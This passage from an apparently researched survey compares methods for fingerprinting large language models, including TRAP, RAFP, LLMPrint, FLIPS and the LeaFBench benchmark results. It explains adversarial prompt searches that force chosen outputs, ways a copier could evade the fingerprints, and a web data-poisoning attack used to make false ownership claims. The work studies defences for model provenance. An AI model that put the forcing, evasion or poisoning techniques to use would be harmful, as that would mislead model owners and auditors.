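| "Task" | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| "colon" | 4.1 | 4.7 |

The replacement that looks best would increase the loss, but the search can only find this out by running the model. In 256 rounds, the search may test 131,072 altered prompts. Jin and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours per question on one graphics processor, or roughly 75 hours for their 50 questions.

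The owner sends text and the service splits it into tokens again, so the tokens may differ from the ones the search chose. The search therefore rejects any string that the source model's tokeniser would split differently.

The resulting prompts look like gibberish; one begins "igoavenquestcionesTasks". The loss rewards only the probability of the chosen answer, so nothing steers the search towards readable text. Jin and colleagues also remove meaning on purpose, since a prefix that repeated "The sun rises in the north!" might mislead unrelated models too. They allow only fragments of words and ban the key word of the false answer, but the prompt quoted above still contains "norte", the Spanish for north.

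TRAP bans all digits and 445 number-related words from its strings. An earlier version banned only digits, and one of its strings included "forty sevenones" and "XIII". Guanaco-13B, which was not the source model, consistently responded to that string with the target number, 4713. For strings made on Llama-2-7B-chat, the full ban reduced false matches from 3.82% to 0.13%.

### Forced numbers and false statements

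The table shows how often each source model gave the chosen number in the TRAP experiments. Each percentage comes from 100 strings, with ten answers per string.

| Source model | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.3% | 95.2% | 76.8% |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0% | 97.0% | 75.5% |
| **Highest rate of false matches** | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.001% |

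A longer number is harder to force a model to produce but less likely to come up by accident. The last figure is the chance of guessing five digits, which Gubri and colleagues used as a minimum when they observed a lower rate of false matches.

TRAP tests whether a service runs one exact model, and the experiments did not cover derivatives. The owner needs the source model's weights for the search, but only text from the suspect. At temperatures below 1, Llama-2-7B-chat still gave the chosen four-digit number at least 81% of the time, but some system prompts largely defeated the method.

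Hu and colleagues later tested TRAP on derivatives of Llama-3-8B, using three-digit numbers. It correctly identified 59.6% of the further-trained models but also wrongly matched 50.0% of the unrelated ones. That 50.0% is hard to reconcile with the 0.83% in the table. The decision rule could explain it, because a model that outputs random three-digit numbers will produce the target at least once in 1,000 answers 63% of the time. Hu and colleagues were also comparing TRAP with their own method, on a task TRAP was not designed for.

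ProFLingo tests whether a suspect model was derived from a source model, using the source model's weights but only text from the suspect. Like conferrable examples for image classifiers, it aims to find mistakes that spread to derivatives but not to other models. A person judges each answer. For example, "North." counts as a match, but "The sun rises over the Atlantic Ocean to the north" does not.

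Jin and colleagues made prompts for Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B-v0.1 and tested each set on eight derivatives and eight unrelated models. Derivatives of Llama gave 12% to 58% of the false answers, and unrelated models gave at most 4%. Derivatives of Mistral gave 14% to 32%, and unrelated models gave at most 2%.

The groups don't overlap, but the gap between them is narrow. CodeLlama's 12% is six answers out of 50, compared with two for the closest unrelated models, a difference of only about 1.5 standard errors. Jin and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10% and acknowledge that it is arbitrary.

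The highest score, 70%, came from Mistral-7B-v0.2, which Jin and colleagues classify as related to v0.1 but not derived from it. They argue that this hardly matters, because only the original developer could train such a similar model. But a similarly trained model still scored higher than any derivative, so a high score alone can't distinguish descent from similar training.

Fine-tuning weakened the fingerprint quickly at first. Training on 40 examples reduced the source model's score from 100% to 72%. The decline then slowed, and the lowest score during training on 240,000 examples was 24%. A model distilled from Llama-2-7b also scored 24%, so some false answers may survive distillation, but it was the only such model tested.

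Both sets of experiments used models from 2023, most with about 7 billion parameters. They showed that a search over text can find usable probes, but their error rates are weak evidence of how well the probes would work on larger models or models trained with newer methods.

### Keeping the model's own answer

*RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps whatever answer the source model gives to a probe, as IPGuard does with labels, instead of forcing an answer chosen by the owner. The method was first released as RoFL.

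The owner starts with a few random tokens and extends them with tokens to which the source model assigns very low probability. The owner records the source model's greedy-decoded answer to this nonsense prompt, then uses GCG to adjust the prompt so that the answer becomes more probable. The full version of the search runs on the source model and two fine-tuned copies at once, with several system prompts, so that the result depends less on any one setting. The owner doesn't restrict the answer to a fixed list, but verification accepts only one exact string.

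Tsai and colleagues expect such answers to survive fine-tuning because the training data will rarely contain anything like the prompts. They support this with a bound on how much one training update can change the logarithm of the answer's probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the change is at most

ηL² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)]

plus a small term of order η². Here η is the learning rate, L is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, n is the number of training examples in the update, and ρ is the share of training prompts that are as unlikely as the fingerprint. The factor ηL² is roughly the change that would result if every example pushed in the same direction.

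With ρ = 0.001, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 0.27, so one update can cause at most about a quarter of that worst case. This is a weak guarantee, because fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of updates. The proof also assumes that the effects of ordinary examples cancel out on average. The proof makes the idea plausible, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

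Tsai and colleagues made ten fingerprints for each of four source models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The unmodified models reproduced all of them, and copies the team fine-tuned reproduced between 93% and 100% on average. Nine public derivatives of Llama 2 7B reproduced between 20% (Meditron, a medical model) and 100%. Five unrelated models reproduced none of the fingerprints.

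RAFP scored higher than ProFLingo on six of the same nine derivatives, equally on two, and lower on Meditron. Some of these differences amount to a single answer because there were only ten fingerprints. ProFLingo also produced one false match on each of two unrelated models.

RAFP tests whether a suspect model was derived from another model, using only text the suspect generates. It worked almost perfectly at temperatures up to 0.7, but storing the weights in 4 bits reduced its success considerably.

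Its prompts are also easy to block. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and it is very high for gibberish. A filter that accepted 95% of ordinary prompts rejected every RAFP prompt. Penalising perplexity during the search helped, at a price:

| Strength of the penalty | Prompts rejected | Source model reproduces | Fine-tuned copy reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
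| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 60% |

Tsai and colleagues also describe a false ownership claim specific to models trained on web pages. The attacker posts an odd prompt and answer online and registers a cryptographic commitment to them. If a developer later trains on that page and the model learns the pair, the attacker can claim to own the model and present a commitment older than the developer's. In a simulation, the model needed fairly few copies of the pair to learn it, although longer answers required more. Removing duplicates from the training data would make the attack harder.

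### A string of choices between two words

Hu and colleagues' own method, LLMPrint, compares two possible first tokens of an answer. Each probe is the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" plus 20 tokens, which GCG adjusts so that the source model gives two similar words nearly equal probabilities.

Let m be the first word's logit minus the second's. The part of the loss that controls the distance from the boundary is

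log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + α|m|

The first term favours a larger lead for the first word, and the second penalises any lead. For α below 0.5, their sum is lowest at a lead of m = ln(1/α − 1). This lead is about 2.2 when α = 0.1. It is zero when α = 0.5, the value Hu and colleagues used, so this part of the loss is lowest at the boundary itself. α therefore has the same role as the margin k in IPGuard. In Hu and colleagues' tests, very small values of α caused more false matches, and very large values caused more missed derivatives.

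The search rarely finds an exact tie, so the owner records a bit for each prompt, 1 if the first word is more likely and 0 if the second is. If the suspect returns only text, the owner collects 100 answers to each prompt and counts their first words. The following counts are invented.

| Word pair | Source model's bit | Fine-tuned copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger, wolf | 1 | 48 and 39, so 1 | 12 and 51, so 0 |
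| lemon, mango | 1 | 55 and 31, so 1 | 44 and 20, so 1 |
| red, blue | 0 | 41 and 46, so 0 | 70 and 8, so 1 |
| violin, cello | 1 | 40 and 43, so 0 | 35 and 9, so 1 |
| rugby, hockey | 1 | 50 and 37, so 1 | 5 and 33, so 0 |
| **Share of bits that match** | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Neither suspect gives the same word every time, but each shows a preference in the counts. The owner sets the threshold by measuring the share of matching bits for some independent models and adding 1.64 standard deviations to the average share. If the average were 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, the threshold would be 0.66, and the owner would flag the copy and clear the other model.

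Hu and colleagues used 13 independent models to set the threshold. They tested five source models against 463 suspect models that had been trained further and 230 that had been quantised. The table gives the share of derivatives recognised.

| Source model | Further training, text only | Further training, with probabilities | Quantised, text only | Quantised, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
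| Llama-3-8B | 94.4% | 95.6% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 89.3% | 90.3% | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 95.8% | 81.2% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96.1% | 95.1% | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 86.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

False matches were rare, at no more than 1.5% with text only and 0.6% with probabilities. But for each source model, the suspects that should not have matched all descended from the other four source models, so there were few independent cases. On two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-14B, the method recognised between 89% and 93% of derivatives from text alone, with no false matches.

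LLMPrint tests whether a suspect model descends from the owner's model. The test takes 300 queries, one for each word pair, if the suspect returns token probabilities, and 30,000 if it returns only text. A list of the 20 most probable tokens works almost as well as the full list. Building the fingerprint takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor in either case.

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the missed derivatives to damage from fine-tuning or quantisation. This explanation fits Mistral, where the missed models that had been trained further had lost an average of 22 percentage points on their worst of three standard tests. It fits the DeepSeek model less well, since the corresponding loss there was about six points.

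The fingerprint also depends on secrecy. A copier who knew the prompts and word pairs could train a copy to reverse its preferences, and the test then recognised none of the copies. When the copier knew the method, its settings and the opening instruction but not the pairs, the test recognised only 16.7% of the copies. When the copier had only a general description of the method, it recognised 96.7%. Since the paper publishes the instruction and the settings, an owner should probably choose different ones.

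Its prompts are easier to disguise than RAFP's. A perplexity filter let 80.7% of them through, and recognition barely fell when the owner used only those. But that filter was more lenient than the one in the RAFP tests, because its designers set it to accept 99.9% of ordinary questions.

### Using the randomness itself

An owner can also fingerprint a model without a search. If the model favours some answers over others when asked to choose at random, the pattern of its choices can serve as the fingerprint, provided the owner samples enough answers to measure it.

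*One Token Is Enough*, from July 2026, applied this approach to 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. It used ten tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or city, each in four languages. Each model answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times if the model was expensive. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

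The study compares two models' answer frequencies, P and Q, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is the entropy in bits. D is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. Suppose a model answers "heads" on 80% of coin flips. A second set of answers from the same model might contain 70% heads, which gives D = 0.01. A different model with 20% heads gives D = 0.28. If the owner compared only one answer from each, the same model would disagree with itself 32% of the time.

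To test a service, the owner compares its answers with those from a trusted deployment of the claimed model and averages D over the prompts. The error rate depends on how many of the 40 prompts the owner uses. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts others. The query counts assume 15 answers to each prompt.

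| Prompts used | Queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The queries are cheap because most answers are only one or a few tokens long. Collecting all 326,047 responses in the study cost $34.44. The method needs no weights or probabilities, even from the reference model.

These error rates come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers, which is the easiest case. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that a provider has substituted another model.

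The study's method can verify a served model, but it is much weaker at showing whether one model was derived from another. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family only 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Nvidia's Nemotron Super, a known derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, presumably because of its extensive further training.

A very close match can still be a useful lead. Answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers typically are to each other. The study presents this as a statistical finding rather than an accusation. The 165 models form 13,530 pairs, so one close pair would need confirmation from other evidence.

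The study also excluded models that always reason before they answer, because the visible word is then not sampled directly from the model's first choice. The same problem could affect LLMPrint on services that hide a model's reasoning.

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) uses longer random answers built from only two tokens. The method asks a model for 500 symbols drawn at random from a pair such as "car" and "sun", then converts the answer to zeros and ones. Because each symbol has only two possible values, the owner can summarise even a long sequence with simple statistics, such as how often it switches from one symbol to the other.

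A fair coin would switch half the time. Suppose a model switches 52% of the time and each switch is independent of the others. In one sequence of 500 symbols, this bias is less than one standard error and easy to miss. Across 32 such sequences, it is about five standard errors.

With real models, one of the two tokens was more than twice as probable as the other at most steps, so the sequence depended largely on the model and its settings rather than on the random draw. FLIPS calculates 57 statistics of the sequence, more than half of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators. A classifier built from decision trees then compares them with those of known models.

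Richardeau and colleagues aim to let a regulator check that a service still runs the configuration the regulator audited, not to detect copying. They therefore treat the same weights with a different temperature or system prompt as a separate configuration, whereas a test of whether one model derives from another should ignore such changes. Their benchmark has 237 configurations of 25 open models.

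FLIPS picked the right configuration 60.1% of the time from eight queries, 76.6% from 32 and 82.6% from 64, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. FLIPS seldom confused different base models, and most errors were between system prompts or levels of quantisation. It needs only text from both the reference and the service. With 32 queries, it uses fewer than the one-word test, but can produce up to 16,000 tokens.

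An earlier version of the paper reported 96.2% from eight queries. Some statistics were undefined for certain sequences, and the software filled each gap with the average for that configuration in both the training and test data, so the right answer could be inferred from the filler values. Without this leak, the original method scored 24.6%. The current figures come from a redesigned version of the method.

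FLIPS performs much worse on configurations that are missing from its reference set. When Richardeau and colleagues withheld 10% of the configurations, FLIPS labelled 41.1% of the samples from the withheld ones as unknown, and only 22.9% of its "unknown" labels were correct. In 90.9% of cases, the closest match among the known configurations differed from the withheld one in a single respect, such as the temperature or the system prompt.

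## How the language-model methods compare when tested together

The error rates given so far mostly come from researchers who tested their own method on models they chose. To compare methods on equal terms, Shao and colleagues built the benchmark LeaFBench and ran eight methods on it. The two that compare weights separated related from unrelated models almost perfectly, while the four that use only a model's answers missed most of the related models.

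### The models in LeaFBench

LeaFBench covers seven model families: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama. Every family except TinyLlama includes a base model, which simply continues a text. All seven include an instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to answer requests, and other variants.

| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6 |
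| Instruction-tuned | 7 |
| Fine-tuned | 18 |
| Fine-tuned through a small set of weights | 9 |
| Quantised | 9 |
| Merged | 9 |
| Distilled | 7 |
| General system prompt | 14 |
| Role-playing system prompt | 14 |
| System prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 14 |
| Changed sampling settings | 21 |
| Retrieved documents added | 7 |
| Paraphrased queries or noise in the logits | 14 |
| **Total** | **149** |

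Shao and colleagues count these as 13 techniques, although the first leaves the model unchanged. They downloaded the 65 models in the first seven rows from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and each has its own weights. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models again, each run in 12 different ways.

The six base models and seven instruction-tuned models also serve as source models. Pairing each of the 13 with all 149 suspects gives 1,937 pairs. According to the published model list, about 279 of these count as related because both models come from the same family. A test that labeled every pair unrelated would be right about 86% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. More informative measures are AUC and the share of related pairs a method detects while wrongly flagging at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

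### Two ways to compare weights

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) treats a model's weights as one long vector and finds that further training hardly changes the vector's direction. The vectors of models derived from LLaMA-7B kept a high cosine similarity to the original's, while those of independently trained models had a similarity of almost zero. Training a copy to change its vector's direction on purpose quickly made its performance worse.

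A copier can also change the direction without any training, by rearranging the weights. An attention layer has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, but its attention scores depend only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The copier can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix C and undo the effect in the key matrix:

(W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

If the matrices were single numbers, 2 and 3 might become 20 and 0.3, which still multiply to 6. HuRef therefore compares products of matrices, in which such changes cancel out. It also includes the token embeddings in the products, so reordering the embedding dimensions has no effect either.

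Yoon and colleagues used the parameter-distribution fingerprint to accuse Huawei. For each of the two models being compared, the method calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gives four lists with one number per layer. It then correlates each list with the other model's corresponding list. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches the shorter lists by interpolation.

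The following invented example has four layers and one kind of matrix.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.99 |
| Independent model | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.53 |

Yoon and colleagues state that their method also withstands rearranged weights, and reordering the weights within a matrix does leave its standard deviation unchanged. But a copier could double the query matrix and halve the key matrix in some layers. The attention scores would stay the same, but the pattern of standard deviations across layers would change. HuRef should withstand this because it compares the product of the two matrices.

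### Activations and gradients

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare what happens inside two models when both read the same texts. They record the activations of one layer for each of 200 texts and calculate how similar every text's activations are to every other's. This gives a 200-by-200 table for each model. With K and L for the two tables, after centring them so that every row and column averages zero, the similarity of the models is

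CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. CKA stands for centred kernel alignment, and here it is simply the cosine similarity of the two tables. The calculation closely resembles sample correlation for classifiers, with activations in place of answers. At layer 18 of Llama-2-7B, the similarity averaged 0.997 for derivatives and 0.222 for unrelated models.

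Shao and colleagues trace this approach back to DeepJudge, which compared classifiers' activations neuron by neuron. A later method, EasyDetector, trained a simple classifier on the source model's activations and checked whether it still worked on the suspect model's. REEF's advantage is that its tables are the same size however many neurons a layer has, so it can compare a model with a pruned copy whose layers are narrower. Reordering the neurons also doesn't affect the result.

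However, the result depends on the texts. *SELF* reports REEF's similarity between Llama2-7B and seven unrelated models on five collections of text. The similarities ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the collection that Zhang and colleagues used, and from 0.59 to 0.68 on SST2, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. An accuser could therefore make unrelated models look considerably more alike by choosing the texts.

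The gradient method is Shao and colleagues' adaptation of TensorGuard. It adds random noise to a model's internal numbers as the model runs, then calculates the gradients of the model's error. The fingerprint is a set of summary statistics of these gradients, such as their mean and standard deviation. TensorGuard compared fingerprints by distance, but Shao and colleagues found that a few large values could dominate the distance, so they used correlation instead.

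### Methods that read only the answers

LLMmap sends eight queries and, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes it, uses a trained model to identify the exact model version. According to *AdaptPrint*, a search selects queries that different models answer differently but each model answers consistently. In LeaFBench, a neural network turns the answers into a vector, and the test compares the source and suspect models' vectors by cosine similarity.

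Model equality testing (MET), by Gao and colleagues, treats the answers as two statistical samples. It draws many answers to the same prompts from each model and tests whether both sets could come from one distribution. Let S(A, B) be the average similarity of an answer from model A and an answer from model B, based on how many positions in the two texts agree. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

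S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 S(A, B)

Suppose two answers from the same model agree at 30% of positions on average. If answers from A and B also agree at 30%, the statistic is zero. If they agree at only 10%, it is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. MET is meant to check whether a service runs exactly the model it advertises, so it should reject a fine-tuned copy, which is a different model.

Shao and colleagues also included TRAP, which searches for prompts that make a model output a chosen number, and a simple baseline of their own, sentence embedding fingerprinting (SEF). SEF averages the embeddings of a model's answers to questions about reasoning, ethics, medicine and programming, then compares different models' averages by cosine similarity.

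### The overall ranking

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distribution | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Forced answers | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | Samples of answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Encoded answers | 0.632 | 25.3% |
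| SEF | Encoded answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

Both weight methods had a perfect AUC for 12 of the 13 source models. For the other, TinyLlama, HuRef's AUC was 0.937 and the parameter-distribution fingerprint's was 0.877. The weight methods took under a minute to test four models, whereas TRAP took about three hours.

TRAP had the highest AUC of the black-box methods but detected the fewest derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate. An owner who wants to avoid false accusations would do better with MET, despite its lower AUC.

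Even MET's 35.6% is less impressive than it seems, because the two models have identical weights in about 97 of the 279 related pairs. In these pairs, either a model is paired with itself, or an instruction-tuned model is paired with the same model under a different system prompt or other setting. A test that recognised only these pairs would detect 35% of all related pairs, and no black-box method in the table did noticeably better.

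### Why comparing weights still works

A weight comparison does not use the suspect model's answers, so it avoids the difficulties label matching has with long, variable text. System prompts and retrieved documents do not affect it either.

The size of language models makes it easier to distinguish a fine-tuned copy from an unrelated model by comparing weights. Two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning adds a relatively small change to the existing weights. If that change is a tenth as long as the original vector and at right angles to it, the similarity is still 1/√1.01, or 0.995. Li and colleagues' poor results with classifiers' weights don't contradict this, because their comparison counted only identical layers.

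Shao and colleagues suggest that activations and gradients are less distinctive because the two models process the same inputs, which may make unrelated models respond alike. REEF's results vary across collections of text, which fits this explanation.

### Losses when the weights change

The next table gives the AUC for each way of changing the weights. "Small-set" means fine-tuning through a small set of weights.

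| Method | Fine-tuned | Small-set | Quantised | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distribution | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| Gradient | 0.731 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.886 |
| TRAP | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
| MET | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
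| LLMmap | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| SEF | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.516 |

MET does no better than guessing on fine-tuned models, as its purpose would suggest. TRAP performs best of the four black-box methods, particularly on quantised models, but even its results are too weak to support an accusation.

In the last column, LeaFBench groups a distilled model with the model whose weights it started from, not with the teacher whose answers it learned. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, counts as a Qwen model. The perfect scores for weight comparison therefore show that Qwen's weights remain recognisable after training on another model's answers, not that weight comparison can identify the teacher.

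This may explain why Liu and colleagues describe weight fingerprints as typically weak against strong changes such as distillation or merging. For merging, the benchmark supports that description only in an extreme case. According to *SELF*, dot-v2.7 contains so little of TinyLlama that HuRef, REEF and SELF itself all failed to detect the link. That comparison did not include the parameter-distribution fingerprint, but its perfect AUC on merged models in Shao and colleagues' tests implies that it recognised dot-v2.7.

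### Deployment settings and the type of source model

Deployment settings did less damage. The first column of figures gives the AUC for instruction-tuned models run normally.

| Method | Normal | General prompt | Role-playing prompt | Changed sampling | Retrieval | Paraphrase or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.757 | 0.728 | 0.762 | 0.757 | 0.697 | 0.767 |
| MET | 0.725 | 0.659 | 0.719 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.710 |
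| LLMmap | 0.682 | 0.650 | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.670 |
| SEF | 0.631 | 0.585 | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.568 | 0.603 |

The largest drop in score was 0.066, for MET with a general system prompt. Retrieval lowered three of the four scores and slightly raised LLMmap's. These effects are smaller than the earlier examples of services with added instructions and documents might suggest. But LeaFBench has only one retrieval set-up per family and a handful of prompts, and an operator who wanted to hide a model could write much more disruptive prompts.

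The type of source model mattered far more. The averages below cover the six families that have both types.

| Method | Average AUC, base model as source | Average AUC, instruction-tuned model as source |
|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| MET | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| LLMmap | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| SEF | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Shao and colleagues think the most likely reason is that instruction-tuned models answer more predictably, whereas base models continue a prompt in more varied ways. The benchmark's composition probably contributes too, because more than half of each family consists of the instruction-tuned model under various settings. When that model is the source, many of the suspects have exactly the same weights as the source, but when the base model is the source, all of these suspects have had further training.

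The split is especially clear in the partial AUC, which considers only false positive rates up to 5% and is scaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. MET scored 0.763 on models with role-playing prompts. A test would score exactly the same if it recognised all of these models when the source was instruction-tuned and none when it was a base model. MET therefore seems to have handled the role-playing prompts themselves but failed on the difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

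A black-box test is therefore most useful to an owner when the suspected copy is an instruction-tuned model that the copier has hardly altered. It is least useful to the developer of a base model, because copiers will nearly always train the model further.

### Limits of the comparison

The largest model in LeaFBench has 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are far larger. Separately trained models of any size should remain distinct because they have so many weights, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Larger models could be easier or harder to tell apart by their behaviour, so the black-box scores are harder to extrapolate.

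LLMmap, MET and TRAP were also at a disadvantage because they were not designed to find derivatives. Shao and colleagues cut TRAP's search to 100 rounds to save time. They report that this was enough, but they don't give results for a longer search. ProFLingo, RAFP and LLMPrint, which do look for derivatives through restricted or fixed answers, were not among the eight methods tested. The low scores for black-box methods therefore don't show how well the best of them would do.

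The weight methods had an easier test in one respect, because LeaFBench's two forms of deliberate interference alter the queries or the logits but not the weights. The benchmark also has no pruned models. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that weight fingerprints are fragile under rearrangement, pruning and very long fine-tuning, and they designed REEF to withstand all three. LeaFBench reverses their ranking for the ordinary derivatives people publish, but it does not show which method is best against a copier who deliberately disguises the weights.

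HuRef also needed an adjustment for newer models. In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, several query heads share one key head, so the matrices no longer match in size. Shao and colleagues repeated the key and value heads to make the sizes match.

### Later results on the same models

*SELF* repeated the weight comparison on the 65 LeaFBench models that have their own weights. This test is harder because it excludes the 84 suspects whose weights are identical to those of an instruction-tuned model. HuRef's AUC fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.987, and its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 94.3% to 88.8%. SELF had an AUC of 0.986 and a detection rate of 97.9%.

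SELF uses the same query and key matrices as HuRef but leaves out the embeddings. It compares the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. Rearranging the weights doesn't change these values. Because the method uses no input tokens, it avoids the false claim that *SELF* demonstrated against HuRef.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a perfect AUC for both its own weight-based method and an adapted version of HuRef, so the AUC can't show which is better.

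Black-box methods have improved more, but they started from a much lower level. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers change when the owner replaces a few words of a prompt with similar ones. They argue that an answer loses information about the weights as it passes through the model's non-linear functions, and that the rate at which answers change preserves more of this information. Their proof covers a single simplified unit with normally distributed inputs, so it motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works for a whole language model.

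ZeroPrint uses two unfinished pieces of program code as prompts, with four altered versions of each. It collects 20 answers to each of these ten prompts, 200 in total, and converts the prompts and answers to embeddings. A regression then estimates how each change in the prompt affects the answer, producing a matrix that serves as the fingerprint. Taking only one answer per prompt lowered the AUC from 0.720 to 0.607, which shows how much random sampling interferes with the fingerprint. With 14 altered versions of each prompt, the AUC rose to 0.778, but this required 600 queries.

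SetPrint, from November 2026, also uses 200 answers, but it alters prompts by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. For each altered prompt, Han and colleagues calculate the direction in which the average answer moves. With rᵢ and sᵢ for these directions in the source and suspect models, and r̄ and s̄ for their averages over all K alterations, the score is

(1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄)

Subtracting the averages removes the part of a model's response that is common to all typing errors and leaves its reaction to each specific error. Without this step, the detection rate fell from 40.3% to 33.3%. When Han and colleagues randomly mismatched the alterations between the two models, the AUC fell to 0.494, so the score depends on the models reacting similarly to the same errors.

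| Method, all on the 1,937 LeaFBench pairs | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| SetPrint | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| LLM DNA with a trained classifier | 0.806 | 29.2% |
| REEF, for comparison | 0.896 | 63.4% |

Han and colleagues ran LLM DNA, another method that compares answers, but took several of the other baseline results from the ZeroPrint paper and left out TRAP. When they reran ZeroPrint, its AUC was almost the same as before, but its detection rate was 32.0%. Of the related pairs, 35% have identical weights. SetPrint is the only one of these black-box methods with a detection rate clearly above that share, and it still misses about three in five related pairs.

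Hu and colleagues reported much higher detection rates for LLMPrint, but on a different set of models. The difference could come from LLMPrint's carefully searched prompts or from an easier set of suspect models, so the method can't be placed in this ranking until someone runs it on LeaFBench.
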